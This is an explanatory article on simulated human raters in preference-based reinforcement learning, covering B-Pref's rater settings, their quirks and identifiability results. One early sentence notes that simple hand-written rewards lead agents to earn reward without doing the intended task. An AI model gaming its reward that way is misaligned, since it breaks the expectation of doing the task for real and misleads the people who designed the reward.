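# Simulated noisy human raters for preference-based reinforcement learning

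## Learning from comparisons, and why benchmarks simulate the rater

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act by showing people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asking which clip is better. Their answers take the place of a numerical reward that an engineer would otherwise have to write by hand. Because people are slow and expensive, researchers usually develop and compare these methods using a second program that knows the numerical reward and answers the questions instead. Some of these programs always answer correctly, while others are designed to make errors as a person would.

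### A robot that learns to walk

Suppose a two-legged robot in a physics simulator has to learn to walk. The program controlling it is called the agent. At every time step, the agent receives the robot's state (roughly, the positions and speeds of its joints) and sends back an action, a set of forces to apply at those joints. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, which in current work is nearly always a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulator also returns a reward at each step, a number that is high when the robot is upright and moving forward. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

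Somebody has to write that reward function, which is feasible for walking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is much less clear how to write one. A simple reward that only roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what was intended. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. But a person who can't write the reward function or control the joints can usually see which of two robots is walking better. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

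Each clip shows a segment, a run of H consecutive states and actions. A query is a pair of segments, and the rater's answer is a label. The 2017 experiments used clips of one to two seconds as a compromise. Single frames were much less useful per query. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

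### The training loop

Most later work has kept the loop of the 2017 paper:

1. The agent acts in the simulator under its current policy, and the system stores the resulting behaviour.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the stored behaviour and sends them to the rater.
3. It fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the labels so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's output in place of the true reward, and the loop starts again.

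Fitting the reward model is the step that turns comparisons into numbers. The model, written $\hat r$, assigns a number to each state and action. The learner adds these numbers up over each segment and converts the two totals into a probability that the rater will prefer the first one:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

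This is the softmax preference rule, also known as the Bradley-Terry model after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. Training then looks for the reward model that minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{queries in } D} \Big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

Here D is the set of labelled queries, and p is the probability, under the preference formula, that the rater prefers the first segment of a query. The label is a pair of weights, (μ₁, μ₂): (1, 0) if the rater preferred the first segment and (0, 1) if the rater preferred the second. Suppose the reward model gives the first segment of the walking robot a total of 3 and the second a total of 2. Under the formula, the rater picks the first with probability 0.73. If the rater does pick it, the query adds 0.31 to the loss. If the rater picks the second,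 the query adds 1.31, and training pushes the two totals closer together or reverses their order.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Adding the same constant to every step's reward therefore doesn't change the predicted preference when the segments are equally long, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to a fixed mean and spread before the agent used it.

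The formula also relies on assumptions about the rater. It weights every step of a clip equally, as if people didn't care when in the clip something happens. It implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues instead thought people have some constant chance of answering wrongly, however clear the case. They assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was chosen uniformly at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

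The rater has to be available throughout training to judge new behaviour as it appears. When the same group used only labels from the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played volleys that went on indefinitely.

### Prefer, tie, or can't tell

For the human part of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a sentence or two about each task, and showed them pairs of clips. A contractor could choose the left or right clip, press "tie", or press "can't tell". A choice put the label's full weight on the preferred segment. A tie split the weight evenly, which is still informative because the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the two totals are equal. In the example above, a tie would add 0.81 to the loss. If the contractor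 pressed "can't tell", the system discarded the query.

Contractors had instructions to select the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For the walking robot, movement to the right came first, and the height of the robot's centre settled near-ties. A sum of rewards can only approximate such a ranking of criteria. For the Atari games, contractors were to save "can't tell" for real confusion. For a pendulum task, they were told to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", where it had swung off the screen. How often people tie or skip thus depends in part on the task and the instructions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept the same set of answers and the same loss.

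### Why researchers simulate the rater

Human raters are affordable for a single training run. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per query, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing.

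A benchmark multiplies the labelling time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) repeated each experiment ten times in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, with budgets of 500 to 2,000 queries for walking tasks and 10,000 to 20,000 for tasks with a robot arm. At three to five seconds per query, ten runs of one method on one arm task would take between 83 and 139 hours of uninterrupted judging with the smaller budget. A second method would take as long again, because a differently trained agent produces different clips and the old labels do not cover them. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that preferences yield only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. They compared three training set-ups under four label budgets on nine games, with three runs of each, for a total of more than three hundred training runs, and used a program as the rater for most of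 their work.

A simulated rater responds immediately and keeps to the schedule, whereas the 2017 contractors worked at uneven rates, so labels could cluster in one phase of training. Two laboratories can also use exactly the same simulated rater, which isn't possible with human contractors.

If a known reward function generates the labels, the experimenter can also use it to score the trained agent. Lee and colleagues divide the agent's average return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the reward itself. For the robot-arm tasks, they report the success rate instead. Experimenters can compute the same kind of score when humans provide the labels, but a low value could then mean either that the method learned badly or that the people wanted something other than what the reward function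 measures. For instance, the standard rewards for simulated robots penalise large forces at the joints, a penalty Christiano and colleagues removed because a viewer cannot see forces. A simulated rater removes this ambiguity only because the same function determines both the labels and the score.

### Simulated raters before B-Pref

The earliest simulated raters in this line of work were noisy. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) built an automated expert that knew a good target policy for each of four small control problems, including balancing a bicycle. Given two clips that began in the same state, the expert calculated how far each deviated, on average, from what the target policy would have done. It added normally distributed noise to the difference between the two deviations, then picked the clip that came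 out closer. It erred more often when the clips were similarly close to the target policy. The task's reward was used only for evaluation. The learner succeeded on all four problems, but it interpreted the answers with the same statistical model that had produced them, an advantage it would not have with human raters.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) uses a different noise model. The rater never errs when the gap in true utility between two behaviours exceeds a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly as the gap shrinks, reaching one half when the behaviours are equally good. The experiments emulated users of varying competence in a grid world of 25 squares, and separately varied how competent the learner assumed the user to be. An emulated user of the same competence made more mistakes when the learner underestimated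 it. A learner that did so improved more slowly and showed the user pairs that were harder to tell apart, so the error rate depended partly on the queries.

The group had also tried a real robot. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag themselves taught a small wheeled robot to drive up to another one. The task was very simple, but in one of the five runs the person giving the feedback made one mistake, preferring a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. The robot went astray and recovered one query later.

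The deep-learning work that followed mostly left out the noise. In addition to human contractors, Christiano and colleagues used a perfect simulated rater, which always picks the segment with the higher return and declares a tie only when the returns are equal, as happens in Atari games when neither clip includes any scoring. Ibarz and colleagues also based their synthetic answers on the game's true reward. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) worried that people who give thousands of labels will tire and make more errors, but their initial synthetic human replies immediately and always prefers the higher reward. The rater in the main tests of PEBBLE, a 2021 method that needs fewer queries than its predecessors and has since become a common baseline, also always prefers the higher reward.

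Lee and colleagues, three of whom had also written PEBBLE, called this kind of evaluation unrealistic because no person answers perfectly. Their benchmark, B-Pref, starts with the perfect rater and separately adds a softmax choice, extra weight on recent steps, skipped queries, ties and random errors. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes B-Pref as the first benchmark to evaluate preference-based methods consistently without costly human feedback, although Lee and colleagues cite an earlier suite of simple diagnostic tasks.

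Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observe that most robotics research on human preferences still relies on perfect raters because of cost, and that the lack of noise can itself hamper learning. Studies that do use people typically use them for a small check at the end. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot that opens a window. They were asked to avoid ties and saw each segment's cumulative reward above the clip as a "soft reference", so their labels are not quite independent of the reward that a simulated rater would have used. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, and most of the difference comes from one two-legged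 walking robot.

Researchers who have only simulated labels must argue that their results will carry over to human raters. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) makes this argument explicitly. It acknowledges that its perfect labels differ from human ones in their form, abundance and lack of noise. When noise is added in its experiments, performance declines gently, which the paper takes as some assurance that its methods will work with people. That inference is reasonable if the added noise is like human noise. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, gives reason for caution from related work on training from direct praise and criticism. It reports that, in experiments with synthetic feedback, whether an algorithm converged depended critically on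 whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumes. How much a good score with a simulated rater shows about learning from people therefore depends on how closely the simulated answers resemble human ones, and on how much the differences reduce the learner's performance.

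## How the simulated rater produces a label

B-Pref's simulated rater, which Lee and colleagues call SimTeacher, is a short program that takes a query and usually returns a label. It receives the ground-truth reward at every step of both segments, and five settings control how it uses those rewards. The program first checks whether to skip the query, then whether to declare a tie. If it does neither, it picks one segment in a random draw that favours higher reward, then reverses that choice with a small fixed probability.

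Suppose two clips of the walking robot last four steps each. In clip A, the robot walks well, then stumbles and falls. In clip B, it gets up from the ground and walks away.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Segment return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Clip B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A perfect rater narrowly prefers A. The benchmark's own segments are longer, at 50 steps for walking tasks and 25 for robot-arm tasks. The two segments in a query always have the same length, because a longer one could collect more reward just by lasting longer.

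### Skipping and ties

Write $G(\sigma)$ for the segment return, the plain sum of the rewards in segment $\sigma$. The program skips the query and returns no label if

$$\max\big(G(\sigma^1),\, G(\sigma^2)\big) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ is the skip threshold. Because the test looks at the larger of the two returns, one good segment is enough to get an answer. With a skip threshold of 1.85, the rater answers the example query, since A's return of 1.9 clears the threshold even though B's 1.8 does not. With a threshold of 2, it skips. Lee and colleagues reason that a person who sees the desired behaviour in neither clip would rather call the two incomparable and discard the query.

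If the query survives, the program compares the gap between the returns with the tie threshold, $\delta_{\text{tie}}$. It declares a tie if

$$\big|G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^2)\big| < \delta_{\text{tie}}$$

If the gap is smaller than the tie threshold, the label is (0.5, 0.5), the same even split that Christiano and colleagues used when a contractor pressed "tie". In the example the gap is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 produces a tie and a threshold of 0.05 does not. This step models a person who can't see, or doesn't care about, differences below a certain size. As the gap grows past the threshold, the probability of a tie drops abruptly from 1 to 0.

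The order of the skip and tie tests matters when both are switched on. If rewards are never negative and both segments' returns are below some number, the gap between them must be below that number too. So with equal thresholds, every pair that the skip test removes would also have counted as a tie. If the tie test came first, the skip test would never remove anything, and the learner would receive a "these are equal" label for every pair of bad segments. Because the algorithm runs the skip test first, the learner gets no label for those pairs, and ties come only from pairs with at least one segment above the threshold.

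### The softmax draw

Most queries pass both tests, and the program then has to choose. It uses the softmax preference rule, the same formula that the learner uses to predict labels, with two additions:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G_\gamma(\sigma^1)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\, G_\gamma(\sigma^1)\big) + \exp\big(\beta\, G_\gamma(\sigma^2)\big)}, \qquad G_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

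The determinism parameter β sets how strongly the rater's choice depends on the rewards, and a recency discount γ below 1 makes earlier steps count less. When γ = 1, all steps count equally and $G_\gamma$ is the ordinary segment return.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described the rule in a 1952 paper. They gave each item to be ranked a positive strength and set the chance that one item beats another to the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Sun, Shen and Ton note that the model and its refinements have been used since the 1950s to rate skill and predict wins in board games and sports.

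Two psychologists arrived at similar ratios in different ways. In 1957, Roger Shepard modelled how often people confuse one stimulus with another by making the probability of each response proportional to the similarity between the stimuli. In 1959, Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a fixed positive value and that people choose it with a probability proportional to that value.

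Setting a segment's strength to $\exp(\beta G_\gamma)$ in these models gives the simulated rater. The odds of preferring the first segment are then $\exp(\beta \Delta)$, where Δ is the first segment's return minus the second's. Each unit of Δ multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the rater picks X over Y three times out of four, and Y over Z three times out of four, it must pick X over Z nine times out of ten. This is a strong claim about people, which an experimenter could test without knowing anyone's reward function.

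The rater produces the same probabilities if it adds an independent random error to each return and picks the larger result, provided the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The spread of the errors is proportional to 1/β. In this version, the rater has a definite goal but measures each return imprecisely, much like the automated expert of Wilson and colleagues, which used normally distributed noise.

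With γ = 1, A leads by 0.1 in the example. The rater then prefers A with probability 0.525 at β = 1, which is barely above chance, and 0.731 at β = 10. This probability approaches 1 as β approaches infinity, and at β = 0 the rater picks at random.

Lee and colleagues call β the "rationality constant", while Abdelkareem and colleagues describe it as the degree of the expert's determinism. The second description fits better because a rater with an infinite β and a recency discount of 0.9 always gives the same answer to the same query, even though that answer can be wrong according to the task's reward.

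### More weight on the end of the clip

In the example, the recency discount switches the rater's preference from clip A to clip B. With γ = 0.9, the weights on the four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Clip A earned nearly all its reward in the first two steps, so weighting reduces its return from 1.9 to 1.47. Clip B earned most of its reward at the end, so its return falls only from 1.8 to 1.70. Because A's original lead was small, a much milder discount would also reverse the choice, and any γ below about 0.972 gives B the higher return.

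Lee and colleagues weight later steps more heavily because, they argue, people are sometimes short-sighted and may remember and attend to the end of a clip more than the beginning. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the first step has a weight of 0.006, against 1 for the last. The last seven steps carry 52% of the weight, and the first half of the clip carries less than 7%. A robot could therefore spend the first 25 steps on the ground with little effect on the clip's score, as long as it finished upright and moving. In the 25-step clips of the arm tasks, the last six steps carry half of the weight.

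A rater of this kind therefore judges mostly the final moments of the clip. How quickly a γ of 0.9 per step discounts the past also depends on the length of the simulator's time step. If one simulator takes two steps in the time another takes one, the same γ discounts the past twice as fast in seconds. To imitate a person's memory, an experimenter would have to choose γ for each task based on its frame rate.

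The discount applies only to the draw. The skip and tie tests use unweighted sums, even for a short-sighted rater. Suppose the rater in the example has γ = 0.9 and a tie threshold of 0.15. Its weighted returns differ by 0.235, more than the threshold, but the tie test uses the unweighted gap of 0.1 and declares a tie. Conversely, two clips with identical endings and very different beginnings have a large unweighted gap, so they are not declared a tie, but the discount then removes most of the difference and the draw may be close to a coin toss. None of the benchmark's standard raters combines discounting with either test, so the mismatch affects only people who build their own.

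### Random errors

After the draw, the program reverses the chosen label with probability ε, the flip probability. It returns the first segment as the winner if it drew the first and did not flip, or drew the second and did flip. If P is the probability from the softmax, the final probability is

$$P' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,(1 - P) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,P$$

With ε = 0.1, this compresses every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives the chance that the rater labels clip A as better under different combinations of the settings, assuming the query has passed the skip and tie tests.

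| β | ε | All steps equal (γ = 1) | Recent steps favoured (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.087 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.520 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.170 |
| infinite | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Flips represent accidents, such as a person pressing the wrong key. Unlike softmax errors, which become rarer as the gap in quality between two clips grows, flips are equally likely whatever the gap. They barely change the probabilities when the choice was nearly even, and change them most when it was nearly certain. For example, a rater with an infinite β and ε = 0.1 will call a robot lying on its back better than one in full stride in a tenth of such comparisons. The program never flips ties, because it returns them before this step.

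An ε of 0.1 makes the simulated rater wrong 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which gives an error rate of only 5% because half of random answers are right by chance. When Lee and colleagues tried to make the learner less sensitive to wrong labels, they followed the earlier work and trained it on softened labels of 0.95 and 0.05. Those values suit a rater with a 5% error rate, half that of the simulated rater they were using.

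The program's random draws are independent across queries. The rater doesn't tire, grow more careful with practice, or repeat a mistake because it has misunderstood the task. If the learner asked the example query a hundred times with β = 1 and γ = 1, it would get a hundred separate draws, and their average would approach 0.525. The program also scores each step without regard to the steps before it. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which trained agents on both scripted and human labels, notes this about scripted raters and concludes that they do not match real human behaviour exactly.

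### The six standard raters

The five settings allow any mixture of these features. For the benchmark, Lee and colleagues fixed six raters. One is the perfect rater, called Oracle, and each of the other five changes a single setting to isolate its effect. The last column of the table shows each rater's response to clips A and B.

| Rater | Setting that differs from Oracle | Answer to the example query |
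|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0) | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with probability 0.525 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | A, or no label if the threshold is above 1.9 |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | A, or a tie if the threshold is above 0.1 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

Only Stoc and Mistake involve chance. Skip and Equal express no preference for some pairs of segments and rank the rest correctly. Myopic is deterministic, so it makes the same error each time it labels the same pair. Collecting more labels can therefore average out the errors of Stoc and Mistake, but not those of Myopic.

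Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of these raters may match a real person exactly, and say that users can easily build more complex ones by changing several settings at once. This takes some care because the settings interact. For example, lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 in a 50-step clip reduces the total weight on the steps from 50 to just under 10. If one clip is better than the other by 0.05 at every step, the gap in weighted return falls from 2.5 to about 0.5. With β = 1, the probability of a correct choice then drops from 0.92 to 0.62, so shortening the rater's memory also makes it much noisier. Myopic avoids this added noise only because its β is infinite.

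### β = 1 means different things on different tasks

The softmax multiplies the return by β, so multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten doesn't change the label probabilities. For the example query, β = 10 gives A a probability of 0.731, and β = 1 would give the same probability if the rewards were (10, 8, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 6, 10). One therefore can't judge how reliable a rater is from β without knowing the units of the reward.

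This matters for the benchmark because its tasks come from two collections with different reward scales. Two walking tasks, Walker (a two-legged robot) and Quadruped (a four-legged robot), come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the reward for each step is between 0 and 1. Two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, come from Meta-World, where the reward for each step can be as high as 10. Stoc uses β = 1 for all four tasks.

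Suppose one segment is better than the other by 5% of the maximum reward at every step. On a walking task the gap is 0.05 per step, or 2.5 over 50 steps, and Stoc picks the worse segment about once in 13 queries. On an arm task the gap is 0.5 per step, or 12.5 over 25 steps, and Stoc errs about once in 270,000 queries. It would need a β of 0.2 on the arm task to err as often as on the walking task. Comparing a method's results with Stoc on walking and arm tasks therefore partly measures the effect of different amounts of noise.

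Clip length has a similar effect. Doubling the length doubles the gap in return if the average gap per step stays the same. In the walking example, going from 50 to 100 steps would cut the error rate from 7.6% to 0.7%. A person might well judge the longer clips more accurately, but there is no obvious reason to expect a tenfold drop in errors.

Stoc's error rate also changes within a single training run. Early on, when the robot can hardly stand, both segments in a query may earn almost no reward. With returns of 1.0 and 1.5, Stoc picks the better one 62% of the time. Later, when a query pairs a steady stride with a fall, the returns may differ by 20 or 30, and Stoc almost always picks the better one. Its errors are therefore concentrated early in training, when the learner has the least information, whereas Mistake gives one wrong label in ten throughout. Two methods that send different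 pairs to Stoc will also receive labels of different quality, even with identical rater settings.

### A threshold that rises with the agent

Lee and colleagues did deal with differences in scale for the two thresholds. They point out that a fixed number can't work across tasks whose rewards have different scales, and they calculate the threshold from the agent's own performance:

$$\delta = \kappa \cdot \frac{H}{T} \cdot \bar{R}$$

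Here $\bar{R}$ is the current policy's average return over an episode, T is the number of steps in an episode, and H is the number of steps in a segment. Multiplying $\bar{R}$ by H/T gives the average return per segment, and the constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the threshold as a fraction of that amount. Skip and Equal both use κ = 0.1, so their thresholds are a tenth of the average segment return. If all rewards were ten times larger, the threshold would also be ten times larger and the labels would stay the same. Oracle, Mistake and Myopic depend only on which number is larger, so scale doesn't affect them either, which leaves Stoc as the only one of the six raters that depends on the scale of the rewards.

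On Walker, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a segment 50. If the agent's average return is 200, an average segment earns 10, and the threshold is 1. Once the agent has learned to walk and its average return is 900, an average segment earns 45, and the threshold is 4.5. With a budget of 2,000 queries on Walker, the benchmark's main method, PEBBLE, sends the rater up to 200 queries every 20,000 steps. This makes about ten rounds, and the threshold rises between them as the policy improves.

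The same pair of segments can therefore get different labels at different times. Suppose clips A and B came from a 1,000-step task with this kind of reward. At an average return of 200, the threshold for a four-step clip is 0.08, and Equal prefers A. At an average return of 300, the threshold is 0.12, and Equal labels the same clips a tie. The learner keeps its old labels, so its data can include preferences from an early round and ties from a later one for pairs with the same gap.

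The formula for Equal implies that the rater becomes less discerning as the agent improves. Given two 50-step Walker segments with returns of 43 and 47, the rater clearly prefers one when the agent's average return is 200, but calls them a tie when it is 900. A person who has watched a robot for an hour could just as plausibly become more sensitive to small differences. Scaling the threshold with the agent's return still has a practical rationale, because a threshold of 1 would be large for a robot that barely moves and trivial for a robot that walks well.

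Because Skip's threshold moves, the situation the rater was designed to imitate largely doesn't arise. A person asked to judge walking who sees only a robot twitching on the floor might skip nearly every query in the first round. Skip answers most of them, because it compares the clips with the agent's current average rather than with the task. If the twitching robot averages 30 per episode, the threshold is 0.15, and most pairs will exceed it. The learner therefore gets labels at the start of training, when a rater with a fixed standard might provide none. Later the threshold may reach 4.5, and Skip then rejects mainly old clips, because the learner draws its queries from all the behaviour it has stored, including clips from before it could walk.

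### Poor pairs and similar pairs

Lee and colleagues describe Skip inconsistently. They define it as skipping a query when neither segment contains the desired behaviour, but when reporting their results they refer to skipping queries with "similar behaviors". Abdelkareem and colleagues call the skipped queries incomparable but then give a test for low reward. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from unreliable labels, follows the formula in stating that the rater skips when the segments' returns are small.

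The difference shows up in concrete pairs. Take Walker with a threshold of 4.5:

| Return of first segment | Return of second segment | Skip | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 | no label | tie |
| 45.0 | 45.1 | prefers second | tie |
| 3.0 | 40.0 | prefers second | prefers second |

In the first pair, one segment earned 22 times as much as the other, and a viewer might easily see which robot came closer to standing up, but Skip discards the pair because both segments are poor. In the second pair, the robots walk almost equally well and most viewers would struggle to choose, but Skip keeps the pair and gives a confident, correct label.

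The phrase about similar behaviours is partly right. Two returns between 0 and 4.5 can't differ by more than 4.5, so poor segments are at least close in reward, and Equal with the same threshold would call every pair that Skip drops a tie. But segments with similar returns can show different behaviour. For example, a robot lying still and a robot rolling on its back may both get almost no reward. Skip also doesn't model the "can't tell" button in the 2017 experiments, because a person can be confused by two excellent clips, but Skip never drops such a pair.

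### Negative rewards, exact ties and the query budget

Anyone who implements the algorithm from the paper's description has to decide how to handle negative rewards. Four of the six raters are supposed never to skip a query or declare a tie, and both their thresholds are 0. This turns off the tie test, because no gap is smaller than 0, but it doesn't turn off the skip test. If both returns are negative, the larger one is still below 0, and the program skips the query. This makes no difference on most of the benchmark's tasks, and it can't happen on the walking tasks, where rewards are never negative. But some tasks define reward as a negative cost, such as minus the remaining distance to a target. On such a task, even the perfect rater would skip every query until some segment had a return of 0. A skip threshold of minus infinity would avoid the problem.

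The adaptive threshold makes things worse in that case. Suppose an average segment has a return of −10, which makes the threshold −1. Skip answers only if at least one segment has a return of −1 or better, so it would discard an ordinary pair such as −10 and −12. Equal would never declare a tie, because the gap between two returns is never negative. Adding a constant to make the rewards positive would restore both tests, but it would also affect the labels, because it changes the average return used to calculate the threshold.

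The specification is also unclear about how to handle exact ties. With a tie threshold of 0, two segments with equal returns do not count as a tie, and the softmax gives each a probability of one half, whatever the value of β. But under the separate formula that Lee and colleagues give for the perfect rater, the rater prefers the first segment if its return is higher and the second "otherwise", so it chooses the second in every exact tie. Christiano and colleagues had their perfect rater declare a tie in this situation. Exact ties should be rare in the benchmark's tasks, which give some reward for partial progress at nearly every step. In a game where most clips contain no scoring, however, the "otherwise" rule would produce many preferences for the second clip based only on its position.

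The third detail is that skipped queries count against the budget in the training procedure that Lee and colleagues print. Each round makes a fixed number of passes, each of which presents one pair to the rater, and the procedure doesn't replace skipped pairs. If the rater skips 20 of the 100 queries in a round, the learner gets only 80 labels. This is a fair way to count human effort, since a person has to watch both clips before deciding to skip them. But it means that Skip and Oracle supply different numbers of labels for the same budget, so a comparison between them doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. Taken literally, the printed procedure also adds skipped queries to the learner's data with an empty label, but the text makes clear that the learner should discard them.

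The paper's appendix wrongly lists ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make that rater identical to Oracle. The value is 0.1 in the main text and in the instructions that Lee and colleagues published with their code. In those instructions, Stoc is named "Noisy", and a β of −1 stands for an infinite β, meaning a perfectly rational rater. Anyone moving settings from the released code to another implementation has to convert that value first, because in the printed softmax formula a β of −1 would produce a rater that usually prefers the worse segment. The code's settings for skips and ties are also different from the printed algorithm's thresholds. They specify the fraction κ, so 0.1 means a tenth of an average segment's return, while a threshold of 0.1 in the printed algorithm means 0.1 units of reward.

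## Theory: what the labels can reveal about the reward

Suppose a learner knows exactly how the simulated rater works, including all five settings, and can collect unlimited labels for every pair of segments. It then knows how often the rater picks each segment of each pair, but more than one reward function could nearly always have produced those frequencies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) calls a preference rule identifiable if, for any task and any segment length, every reward function that fits the labels perfectly has the same best policies as the true one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) makes the more general point that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if all the remaining candidates give the same result in the intended use.

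The theorems below come from the papers named with them. The label counts and all the results on skips, ties and recency weights are original derivations from B-Pref's formulas. So are a few other calculations, which are marked as original.

### Softmax noise shows how large a gap is

For a rater with a softmax choice, equal weights on all steps and no flips, rearranging the preference formula gives

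$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,\big(G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^2)\big)$$

where P is how often the rater prefers the first segment. The left side is the log-odds of the choice, which the learner can calculate from the labels. In the earlier example, a rater with β = 10 prefers clip A to clip B 73.1% of the time. The odds are 2.72 to 1 and their logarithm is 1, so the gap in return is 1/10, which is exactly the difference between 1.9 and 1.8.

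A perfect rater prefers clip A every time, and would do the same if A's return were 19. Its answers rank the clips but don't show how far apart their returns are. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons therefore reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences.

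Their proof recovers the reward of a single step by having the rater compare that step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. B-Pref always compares segments of equal length, so its labels reveal only differences between returns. Whether the labels determine those differences depends on how the comparisons connect the segments. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that in the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine the items' values up to a constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A softmax rater eventually produces wins in both directions for every pair. A perfect rater never prefers the worse segment, so the condition fails, and a reward model can always fit the labels a little better by increasing the differences between its predicted returns.

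The same contrast appears when a program infers rewards by watching someone act. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the person gradually settles on the best action, an observer can learn at most which action is best. If the person keeps choosing by softmax, the observer can also infer the rewards of the inferior actions, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses them.

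Noisy comparisons can rival numerical scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds that, with normally distributed noise, the best achievable worst-case error scales the same way with the number of items and measurements whether people compare items or score them.

### A gamble that a perfect rater can't settle

Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of segment return don't always identify the best policy. The comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, which is not enough when the agent has to weigh risks. In their first example, the agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that wins 11 half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is better. If the prize were 9 instead, it would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A perfect rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both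 cases, so even a learner with unlimited labels can't tell the two tasks apart. A reward model that sets the prize at 9 perfectly fits the labels from the task where the prize is 11.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves the same result with slightly different numbers. Both proofs show only that a perfect rater's labels are insufficient on at least one task.

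A softmax rater solves the problem, but the number of labels needed depends strongly on β. The table shows how often the rater prefers the winning outcome to the safe one, and roughly how many labels on that pair a learner would need to tell a prize of 11 from one of 9 with a 5% risk of error either way.

| β | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.711 | 1,400 |
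| 0.24 | 0.933 | 0.897 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.99998 | 0.99988 | 50,000 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

With β = 1, the rater picks the worse outcome about once in 60,000 queries if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9, so the learner can tell these prizes apart only from very rare mistakes. For a given gap Δ, the statistical information one label carries about the gap's size is β²P(1 − P). This is largest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the rater picks the worse segment about one time in twelve. Reducing the noise further makes the order of the segments clearer but the size of the gap harder to estimate.

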